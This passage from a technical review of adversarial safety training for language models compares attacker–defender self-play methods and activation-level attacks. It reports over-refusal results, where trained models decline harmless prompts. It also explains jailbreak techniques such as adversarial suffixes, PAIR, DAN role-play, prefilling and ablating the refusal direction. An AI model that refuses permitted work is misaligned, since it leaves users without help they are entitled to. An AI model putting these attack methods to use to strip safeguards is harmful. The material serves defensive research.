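6. Both models update on their own pairs.

One language model makes all the judgements, under different instructions. It separately checks whether each rewrite is faithful and makes its other judgements by comparing pairs, so a seed with two faithful rewrites needs five judgements.

Some invented scores for a harmful seed show how the last comparison works:

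| Rewrite | Reply | Deflection score | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: safe redirection | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | B: partial leak | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | C: general overview with one usable detail | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | D: full compliance | 0 | 9 |

The defender learns to prefer reply A to B and reply C to D. C wins its pair even though it leaks a detail, because the judge only picks the better of the two. In the attacker's pair, rewrite 2 wins because reply C is more compliant than reply A.

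Paulus and colleagues took the idea of using the better of the defender's two replies from "optimistic" algorithms for computing equilibria. The attacker in effect plays against the slightly improved defender that the current update is about to produce. They found that this made the final defender slightly better. It also favours reliable attacks. If a rewrite draws a harmful reply half the time, both replies are harmful only a quarter of the time, and if it draws one 10% of the time, both are harmful only 1% of the time. The rule may therefore leave some rarely successful attacks unexplored, even though they matter to an attacker who can retry.

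### The IPO variant and the moving average

DPO has no natural stopping point when one reply always wins, because a larger margin always lowers the loss a little more. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the margin instead. Writing $h$ for the difference between the two log-ratios in the defender's loss, without the factor $\beta$, the IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

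At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target for $h$ is 5. If the judge prefers one reply 80% of the time, DPO's loss is lowest at $h = 13.9$ and IPO's at $h = 3$. If the judge prefers it every time, DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, while IPO's rises once $h$ exceeds 5. IPO also doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can handle cyclic preferences. As printed in the paper, AdvGame's IPO losses have an extra $\beta$ in front of the logarithms, which would raise the target from 5 to 50, so the released code is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

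The theory behind the IPO variant has each model train against a mixture of its current self and its reference model. Sampling from that mixture is impractical for a large language model, so Paulus and colleagues use a moving average of the weights instead:

$$\bar\pi_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar\pi_t + \gamma\,\pi_\theta$$

The averaged attacker and defender write all the prompts and replies, and the losses update the live models. Training returns the averaged models at the end. DPO can learn from text that another model wrote, so Paulus and colleagues use the same averaging in their main DPO version.

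They set $\gamma$ to 0.95 and call it a decay rate. Taken literally, the formula would make the average 95% live model, so it would barely lag behind the live model. But a decay rate of 0.95 usually means keeping 95% of the old average at each step, which makes the weights in the average about 19 steps old. The second reading is more plausible because removing the average had a very large effect.

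### Results on two models

The table gives each score before and after training with the DPO version. DAN is a collection of role-play jailbreaks that people have shared online.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6% → 4.7% | 25.0% → 7.4% |
| ASR, WildJailbreak | 69.6% → 8.5% | 58.6% → 6.4% |
| ASR, WildGuardTest, adversarial half | 38.6% → 1.2% | 29.7% → 2.1% |
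| ASR, DAN | 36.3% → 10.3% | 49.3% → 42.0% |
| ASR, PAIR | 45.0% → 7.2% | 42.5% → 9.1% |
| ASR, optimised suffixes | 61.6% → 25.3% | 42.8% → 24.4% |
| Compliance, WildJailbreak's harmless prompts | 100.0% → 94.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |
| Compliance, XSTest's harmless prompts | 82.4% → 81.2% | 84.4% → 88.0% |
| MMLU | 71.8% → 71.8% | 69.3% → 69.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 → 61.3 | 33.6 → 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame cut every attack success rate by more than half with little loss on other measures. Optimised suffixes remain the most effective attack on the trained model, which is consistent with the attacker used in training writing only readable text. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against these suffixes (23.4% attack success), but AdvGame did far better against PAIR (7.2% vs. 37.2%).

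Llama refuses nearly a third of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, and DAN prompts still succeed against it 42.0% of the time. The DAN success rate is 43.3% for the IPO version, so the high rate is probably not due to an unlucky run.

The two problems may share a cause. Paulus and colleagues blame Llama's over-refusal on a weak attacker, which would also leave the defender unprepared for DAN. As supporting evidence, they cite their own Self-RedTeam run on Llama, in which the model complied with only 72.8% of the same harmless prompts. But Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for their recommended version of Self-RedTeam on the same model, so the run by Paulus and colleagues may not represent the method at its best.

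Other evidence does support the weak-attacker explanation. AdvGame's Llama attacker starts as an abliterated model, meaning one whose refusals have been removed. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that such models attack poorly without further training. Against GPT-4.1, an abliterated Llama 3.1 succeeded on 14.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 29.0% for an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B.

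Paulus and colleagues also tested three existing defences, all built on the older Llama 3 8B:

| Defence | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN | Compliance, WildJailbreak's harmless prompts | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 4.4 |
| RR | 6.9% | 1.0% | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| LAT | 5.8% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 20.7 |
| AdvGame | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

These figures include the over-refusal results that were missing for Lifelong Safety Alignment. Its model has near-perfect safety scores but refuses almost nine in ten harmless prompts that look suspicious. LAT is a stronger competitor to AdvGame, matching it on both WildJailbreak columns and resisting DAN completely. AdvGame is more useful in general than LAT, although some of the Arena-Hard gap may come from the different starting models.

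Replacing DPO with GRPO removed Llama's weakness on DAN but made its over-refusal worse. The GRPO version had an ASR of 0.3% on DAN and 1.5% on WildJailbreak, but it complied with only 45.6% of the harmless prompts and scored 20.7 on Arena-Hard. Paulus and colleagues prefer DPO and IPO mainly because the Qwen model trained with GRPO was less safe on nearly every test.

### How much of the gain comes from the game

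In one ablation on Qwen, the attacker learned to follow the output format but not to jailbreak better. It still rewrote every seed, so the defender kept receiving new disguised prompts. The ASR on WildJailbreak was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% when the attacker also learned to jailbreak better. On HarmBench the difference was only 0.4 points.

Two later papers on AI agents also compare training both models together with training only the defender. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to build entire tasks for an agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data that the tools return. In its control run, an attacker fine-tuned on examples of such tasks stays fixed while the defender trains. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection by an attacker that can revise its instructions as the agent works. In its control run,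 the defender trains alone on fixed attack templates.

| Method and test | ASR before training | ASR, fixed attacker or templates | ASR, learning attacker | Share of the drop achieved without a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 99% |
| AdvGame, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% | 87% |
| AdvGame, DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% | 82% |
| AgentSafeEvo, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% | 69% |
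| AgentSafeEvo, MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% | 79% |
| CoER, adaptive injections | 41.3% | 31.0% | 28.1% | 78% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on attacks at all. The game itself, in which the attacker learns in response to the defender, contributes a smaller share, but it halves the ASR that remains for AdvGame on WildJailbreak. AdvGame's three tests use ready-made prompts, which may not show the benefit of training against an attacker that adapts. The game contributed a larger share in Adversarial Preference Learning, where training against an untrained attacker achieved only a little over half of the reduction on plain harmful requests.

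Other design choices mattered more in AdvGame. Switching to a pointwise judge raised the ASR on WildJailbreak to 30.8%, and generating text with the live models instead of the moving average raised it to 49.5%. The second figure is nearly three-quarters of the original model's rate, even though the attacker was still learning.

Paulus and colleagues suggest that the average prevents the models from overfitting to their latest changes. Some of the gap in the ablation could also come from the choice of final model, because standard training returns averaged weights and the run without averaging may have returned its live weights. With GRPO, however, generating text from the averaged models raised the WildJailbreak ASR from 22.3% to 55.6%, because GRPO depends on text from the current model.

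In the agent papers, large gains also came from outside the basic game. In AgentSafeEvo, the defender attempts each task several times, and GRPO provides no learning signal if every attempt earns the same reward. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks with varied rewards when training both models. This lowered the ASR on Agent-SafetyBench from 22.9% to 17.8%.

In CoER, training against earlier opponents as well as current ones lowered the ASR from 28.1% to 25.8%. A final supervised stage then lowered it to 0.2%. In that stage, the trained attackers attacked two stronger models, and the defender learned to imitate the 5,760 runs in which those models finished the task safely. Zhang and colleagues report that, with the amount of data held constant, starting from the co-trained defender and collecting the examples with the trained attackers both helped. The game may therefore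 be more valuable as a source of training data than its own ASR suggests. However, the attacker in the 0.2% test had frozen weights, so that figure doesn't show how the defender would fare against an attacker trained specifically to break it.

### AdvGRPO: several rewards and a trained attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft returned to GRPO with a method called AdvGRPO, which addresses two problems: the reward mixes several aims, and the attacker is at first too weak to challenge the defender.

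GPT-4.1 scores each output on several scales, or reward channels. The attack reward is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{\text{intent} \times (\text{harm} + \text{detail})}{200}$$

where each term runs from 0 to 10. A second channel scores the attacker's prompt for faithfulness to the seed, use of the assigned strategy, and coherence. The defender receives $1-\mathcal{A}$ on harmful seeds and a helpfulness score on benign ones. Because harm and detail are added together, a detailed reply can count against the defender even if it is harmless. With scores of 6 for intent, 0 for harm and 8 for detail, $\mathcal{A}$ is 0.24, so the defender earns 0.76, while a flat refusal earns 1. AdvGame's judge would prefer the informative redirection.

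Ordinary GRPO would add the channels together and then compare the totals within a group of outputs. A channel whose scores vary little then has little influence. AdvGRPO first normalises each channel within the group, then adds them, and finally normalises across the batch. In a made-up group of four attacks, the prompt channel has half the weight of the attack channel, as in the paper, and the batch consists of this group alone:

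| Attack | Attack reward | Prompt reward | Advantage, channels added first | Advantage, channels normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, poorly written | 0 | 0.6 | −0.66 | −0.80 |
| Failed, well written | 0 | 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.06 |
| Failed, poorly written | 0 | 0.6 | −0.66 | −0.80 |
| Succeeded, well written | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.65 |

Normalising first nearly triples the gap between well-written and poorly written failures, so the attacker can improve its prompts while successes are still rare. The defender gains less from this directly, because each of its groups has only one channel.

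Before co-training, the attacker trains alone against GPT-4.1. Without this stage, the defender soon dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The attacker and defender then take turns, each training for ten steps while the other stays frozen. Half the defender's prompts are harmless, but they aren't rewritten to look suspicious.

The defender was Qwen2.5-7B in every run:

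| Training | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN | ASR, WildGuardTest | Compliance, WildJailbreak | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| With a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| With a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

General ability barely changed. The larger attacker produced a safer defender, with the clearest gains on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but it also increased over-refusal. Compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell by ten points instead of four, possibly because the defender never trained on harmless prompts in disguise. Each row comes from a single run.

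The ablation is more informative about chance because it uses three random seeds. Each figure is a mean, followed by the standard deviation across seeds:

| Version | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Channels added before normalising | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Alternating every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
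| Attacker not trained beforehand | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that separate normalisation and the pretrained attacker are especially important, but three seeds are too few to establish this. On WildJailbreak, removing either one raised the average ASR by 9 to 10 points, but the standard error of each difference is about as large. The spread between runs is more suggestive, since it roughly tripled in both cases, apparently because some runs turned out well and others badly. There is little sign that turns of ten steps work better than turns of one step. No version keeps the attacker fixed throughout, so we can't tell from the ablation how much the game itself contributes.

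### Why AdvGRPO and AdvGame are hard to compare

Bullwinkel and colleagues list their defender beside AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, but they copied the rival scores from AdvGame's paper. The two teams measured differently, as their scores for the same untrained Qwen2.5-7B show:

| Test | Untrained, AdvGame's paper | Untrained, AdvGRPO's paper | AdvGame | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, HarmBench | 31.6% | 18.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
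| ASR, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 85.9% | 8.5% | 21.2% |
| Compliance, XSTest | 82.4% | 95.6% | 81.2% | 93.6% |

Both teams used the same evaluation software, but Paulus and colleagues replaced its judges with GPT-4o and had it judge harmfulness instead of refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the recommended classifier for each test.

AdvGRPO's apparent 12-point lead on XSTest is therefore almost meaningless. Relative to their own starting points, AdvGame lost 1.2 points of compliance and AdvGRPO lost 2.0. The tie on HarmBench is equally misleading, because AdvGame cut successful attacks by 85% and AdvGRPO cut them by 75%. These relative changes favour AdvGame on safety, but they only roughly correct for the use of two different judges. A proper comparison would run both defenders through the same tests.

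### Broader attackers

Later work has concentrated on training the defender against a wider range of attacks. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides possible attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. The attacker names the cell it is using and earns a bonus of up to 1 for choosing one that past successful attacks have rarely used. A failed attack earns half the bonus.

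DACE also replays old attacks. Safety Self-Play drops a stored attack after one sufficiently safe answer, which may have been luck, whereas DACE estimates how dangerous each attack still is from a count of its successes and failures. It shrinks both counts by 10% every round so that recent results count more. A new attack starts with an estimate of 67%. One refusal in the next round lowers it to 49%, and the attack stays. A second refusal in the following round lowers it to 38%, below the 45% threshold, and DACE removes the attack. To choose what to replay, DACE draws a random value from the range of plausible danger levels for each attack and replays the attack with the highest value, so little-tested attacks are also replayed sometimes.

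On Llama 3.1, DACE reduced the ASR on DAN from 51.7% to 2.0%, while compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell only from 99.2% to 96.0%. AdvGame's two weak spots on Llama are therefore not inherent in training two models together. MAGIC, the earlier two-model method on which DACE builds, also largely avoided them, with an ASR of 5.0% and compliance of 96.8%, so DACE's wider coverage and new replay rule can account for only a small part of the contrast with AdvGame.

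The classifier that graded these tests also supplied DACE's training reward, so Yu and colleagues ran new attacks on HarmBench requests with GPT-4o as the judge. On Llama, PAIR's success rate fell from 37.2% to 7.2% with DACE, compared with 20.9% with MAGIC. Qwen2.5-7B improved less. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds its own library of strategies, still succeeded 42.8% of the time, down from 75.0%, and the multi-turn attack X-Teaming succeeded 79.1% of the time.

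In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train four attackers and four defenders instead of a single pair, each a small adapter on a shared frozen model. They report that a single pair settles on one strategy and then stops learning. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) also saw attacks become less varied in all three runs of a GRPO attacker against a DPO defender.

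In Peer Pressure, each attacker faces the same frozen group of defenders as its peers, and its advantage is its reward minus the average reward of peers given the same task. This cancels out the difficulty of the task. Every 50 rounds, the method replaces the weakest adapter with a modified copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. The method is mainly used to find security flaws in code, where the attacker earns a reward only if a real exploit runs. In a separate jailbreak experiment, it lowered the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard. The defender in that experiment is a guard that screens prompts and answers, so the result doesn't show whether training with a population would make a chat model itself safer.

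## Attacking the model's internal activations instead of its prompts

Searching for attack prompts is slow because text is discrete and an optimiser has to try many candidate tokens. The standard search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), finds adversarial suffixes, and a defence called R2D2 runs it during training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one suffix, while their attack, which changes numbers inside the network, needs 20. On one A100 processor, a training step took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with their method.

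The model's activations are the vectors of numbers that represent the text while the model processes it. They vary continuously, so an attacker can use a gradient to decide which way to push them. But the disturbed activations may not correspond to any prompt a person could type. The method is therefore useful only if a model that learns to withstand these disturbances also resists attacks through real prompts.

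### The refusal feature

A transformer represents each token as a vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on one direction in this stream. Removing the direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, built a training method on this finding, which they call ReFAT. They define the refusal feature at layer $l$ as a difference between two averages:

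$$r^{(l)} = \underset{x \in \text{harmful}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \underset{x \in \text{harmless}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; h^{(l)}(x)$$

Here $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the residual stream at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts to answer. For their analysis, the researchers averaged over 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions. To ablate the feature, they change each activation to

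$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^\top h + \bar r_{\text{harmless}}$$

The vector $\hat r$ is the refusal feature rescaled to length 1, so $\hat r^\top h$ measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The second term removes that component, and the third adds the average component of harmless prompts.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and harmful prompts average (2.5, 2) while harmless ones average (0.5, 2). The refusal feature is (2, 0), and $\hat r$ is (1, 0). A harmful request has the activation (3, 4). Removing its component along $\hat r$ leaves (0, 4), and adding the harmless average of 0.5 gives (0.5, 4). The request now matches an average harmless prompt in the refusal direction, and its second number, which might represent the topic, is unchanged.

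### Do jailbreaks weaken this feature?

Yu and colleagues first checked whether real attacks shift activations in the same way. They attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with GCG suffixes, PAIR, AutoDAN and hand-written jailbreak templates, starting from 400 harmful requests. For each attack, they averaged the change in activations from the original requests to the prompts that succeeded. They compared this change with the reverse of the refusal feature using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For all four attacks, the similarity was well above that of a random direction.

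That baseline is easy to beat because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. An attack could pass the test even if most of its effect lay in other directions.

The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers gave the models the successful attack prompts again, but set the component along the refusal direction to its average for the original harmful requests. In the two-number example, an attack might move the request to (1, 6), and the correction would then change it to (2.5, 6). The correction left the attacks' other changes in place, yet the success rates of all four attacks fell sharply.

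A high refusal component did not make the models refuse everything. With the same correction applied to ordinary test questions, no model's MMLU score fell by more than 0.8 points, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, barely changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these attacks must weaken the refusal feature to succeed. It doesn't show that they do nothing else, or that every possible attack must weaken the feature.

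### Replacing the search with a formula

ReFAT's objective is a version of the min-max problem from image classification, with the disturbance $\delta$ added to the activations $H_x$ of a harmful request:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in T(x)} z_\theta(H_x + \delta,\, y_r,\, y_c)\Big], \qquad z_\theta(H, y_r, y_c) = \log p_\theta(y_r \mid H) - \log p_\theta(y_c \mid H)$$

The safety score $z$ is high when the refusal $y_r$ is more likely than the compliant answer $y_c$. The paper prints $z$ as one logarithm divided by the other, which would reverse its meaning. If the refusal has a log-probability of −20 and the compliant answer −40, the difference is 20 and the quotient is 0.5. Swapping the two values lowers the difference to −20 but raises the quotient to 2. The text calls $z$ a log-likelihood ratio, which is a difference of logarithms, so the authors must have meant the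 difference.

ReFAT skips the inner search and uses refusal-feature ablation as its estimate of the worst disturbance. To justify this, Yu and colleagues ranked the feature and 99 random disturbances of the same size by their effect on $z$ for each prompt. Features from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. But even beating 99 random directions in such a large space is far from proof that a disturbance is the worst possible. A gradient search would have been a harder comparison.

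Training goes as follows:

1. Every four steps, the developer samples 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts and recomputes the refusal feature at each layer, because the model's activations shift as it learns.
2. For each batch, a coin toss decides whether to ablate the feature. If so, the developer removes it from the harmful requests in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers.
3. The model trains to refuse the harmful requests, with or without the feature.
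4. It also trains to answer harmless requests, whose activations stay untouched.

The developer doesn't ablate anything after training. Training leaves out the third term of the ablation formula, because computing the harmless average slowed training and barely improved the result. In the two-number example, the request becomes (0, 4) instead of (0.5, 4). The published loss is written as $H(x) - R$, where $R$ is the whole refusal feature. Read literally, that would give (3, 4) − (2, 0) = (1, 4), but the paper's text describes removing the direction, which gives (0, 4).

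ReFAT's training loss also omits the compliant answer in $z$. It raises the probability of the refusal, so ReFAT is imitation training and doesn't use preference pairs.

ReFAT is a game only in a limited sense. The objective has two players, but the attacker is a formula with no weights, no reward and no search for better attacks. The direction changes only because the defender changes. This rules out attacker collapse and judging errors during training, since no attacker learns and no judge gives rewards, but it also limits the attack to weaknesses that the formula covers.

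### What ReFAT achieves

The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same requests, and with CAT, the basic version of Xhonneux and colleagues' method. Yu and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs activations in deeper layers, but only on Llama. Attack success rates are averages across three safety classifiers.

| Model | Training | Compliance, XSTest | ASR, GCG suffixes | ASR, PAIR | ASR, ablation |
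|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 97.2% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| | Refusal training | 96.4% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| | CAT | 96.6% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| | LAT | 98.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| | ReFAT | 97.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 92.4% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| | Refusal training | 88.4% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| | CAT | 83.6% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
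| | ReFAT | 88.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | None | 89.2% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% |
| | Refusal training | 88.4% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% |
| | CAT | 87.9% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% |
| | ReFAT | 88.7% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% |

Refusal training did little against GCG suffixes, so ReFAT's gains there come from the ablation, not the extra refusals. ReFAT and CAT are within about three points of each other on GCG, but ReFAT has a lower attack success rate against PAIR on all three models, with the largest gap on Mistral.

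ReFAT's biggest lead is against ablation, the attack it trains on. Ablation requires access to the model's weights, so an ordinary user of a hosted model can't carry it out, and someone with the weights could also fine-tune the refusals away. The first two attack columns are therefore more relevant to most deployments.

ReFAT adds half a forward pass per training example, and no backward passes, to ordinary refusal training. CAT and LAT each take 11 forward and 11 backward passes per example, and R2D2 takes 2,566 forward and 6 backward. The paper's claim that ReFAT takes 1,700 times less computation than R2D2 is based on forward passes only. If backward passes are included, R2D2 needs about 1,030 times as many passes as ReFAT, and CAT and LAT each need about nine times as many.

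Some GCG suffixes still broke the ReFAT-trained Llama by pushing it into Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using a more varied set. When they ablated the feature instead of using a suffix, the trained Llama often opened in a friendly tone, as if about to comply, and then refused.

### Searching for the worst disturbance

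Xhonneux and colleagues keep the inner search and apply it to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. The attack adds a small disturbance $\delta_i$ to each token's embedding and limits its length. It then takes ten gradient steps that make a chosen harmful reply $y_l$ more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x + \delta^t)\big)$$

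Unlike ReFAT's formula, this attack adapts to each prompt and to the current defender, but it starts from scratch with each new prompt.

CAT trains the defender to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under the disturbance, and mixes in ordinary conversations to keep it useful. The preference-based version, CAPO, puts the same attack inside the IPO loss and needs no ordinary conversations:

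$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The preferred reply $y_w$ is always the same short refusal. The paper's equation starts with a minus sign, which suits DPO's loss but would push $h$ away from its target if applied to IPO's squared term.

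The defender sees the disturbed prompt, but the reference model sees the clean one. Some invented log-probabilities at the start of training, when the two models are identical, show why this matters:

| Prompt | Refusal | Harmful reply | Gap in favour of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −10 | −14 | 4 |
| Disturbed | −15 | −12 | −3 |

At $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. With a clean reference, $h$ starts at −3 − 4 = −7, and the defender reaches the target only when the gap under attack is 6, so it has to undo the damage and then add a margin. If the reference model also saw the disturbed prompt, $h$ would start at 0 and a gap of −1 would be enough, so training could meet its target while the harmful reply was still more likely than the refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues chose the clean reference because disturbing both prompts made training unstable with DPO.

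Both methods were tested on two small models. In the "worked examples" attack, the prompt contains 64 examples of an assistant complying, followed by the real request.

| Model | Training | ASR, GCG suffixes | ASR, PAIR | ASR, worked examples | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25.0% | 40.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 90.0% |
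| Gemma-2B | None | 70.0% | 27.5% | 42.0% | 100.0% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

CAPO did much better than CAT on Phi-3, except against the worked-examples attack, while the results on Gemma were mixed. The paper's headline figure of "up to 100%" robustness refers to CAPO on Phi-3 and doesn't hold for the worked-examples attack. The tests used only 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points.

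As a control, training with IPO but without the attack lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 points on Gemma and raised it by 2.5 on Phi-3, so the preference loss alone added no robustness. Training with the attack lowered the rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, even when the attack used one gradient step instead of ten.

Continuous attacks don't help in every setting. *SecPO* (2026) tested them as a low-compute addition to DPO against prompt injection, using ten trainable embeddings in each example. All six configurations on Llama 3.1 8B did worse than DPO on fixed text attacks, with attack success rates between 2.2% and 7.0% compared with 1.8%, though the baseline left little room for improvement. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise called MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the continuous ones and takes about as long to run as CAT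 or CAPO.

LAT moves the search deeper into the network. The idea is that later layers represent text more abstractly, so one disturbance there might stand in for many different prompts. Early versions were untargeted, pushing the model away from the desired answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted version that pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. It disturbs the residual stream at four layers, with a separate limit on the size of the disturbance at each, and only at the prompt's token positions.

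On Llama 3 8B, they combined the deeper disturbances with embedding attacks. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% for refusal training alone. For prefilling, an attack that writes the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue, the rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% for refusal training alone. The MMLU score fell by 2.5 points. No run on Llama 3 used the embedding attacks alone, so it is unclear how much the deeper disturbances added.

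Sheshadri and colleagues also show that counting passes overstates how much compute their method saves. On Llama 2, it used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours.

### Over-refusal after latent training

LAT was the defence that cut Llama 3.1's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts from 92.4% to 0.4% in tests by Liu and colleagues. Other tests of LAT look completely different:

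| Measured by | Model | Harmless prompts | Compliance after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Requests written by GPT-4 to resemble the harmful ones in style | 99.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | XSTest, 100 prompts | 98.0% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | WildJailbreak | 68.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak | 82.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest | 0.4% |
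| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 55.2% |

The two XSTest results on Llama can't both be typical of LAT. Yu and colleagues tested the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, while Liu and colleagues tested a different version of Llama. Liu and colleagues say that LAT is sensitive to settings such as which layers it disturbs, so poor settings may explain part of the collapse. The 98.0% may also be too high, because Yu and colleagues used their harm classifiers to measure compliance, and a refusal could count as compliance because it isn't harmful.

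In Liu and colleagues' results, the latent-trained Llama answered most of WildJailbreak's elaborate prompts but almost none of XSTest's short ones. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 similarly refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please". The harmful requests in R2D2's training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse that style. The latent-trained Llama may also have learned to refuse short, direct requests. If so, more varied harmless training prompts might fix much of the problem without changing the attack.

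### One refusal direction or several?

ReFAT relies on the assumption that a single direction at each layer captures what jailbreaks do. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) challenged this by using gradients to search for refusal directions instead of averaging activations. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if removing it made the model answer harmful requests without disturbing its answers to harmless ones.

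They found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n$ of its basis vectors in which no weight $\lambda_i$ is negative. For example, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the basis vectors, then (0.6, 0.8) also controls refusal. They also found directions that are independent in a stricter sense, where removing one doesn't change how the model uses another. A defender that has learned to refuse without one direction might therefore still fail when an attack weakens another.

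Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Removing a direction from a vector with cosine similarity $c$ leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the vector's length, so ablating one category's direction would leave 80% to 92% of another's. However, adding any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, plus others that mostly affect the style of the refusal.

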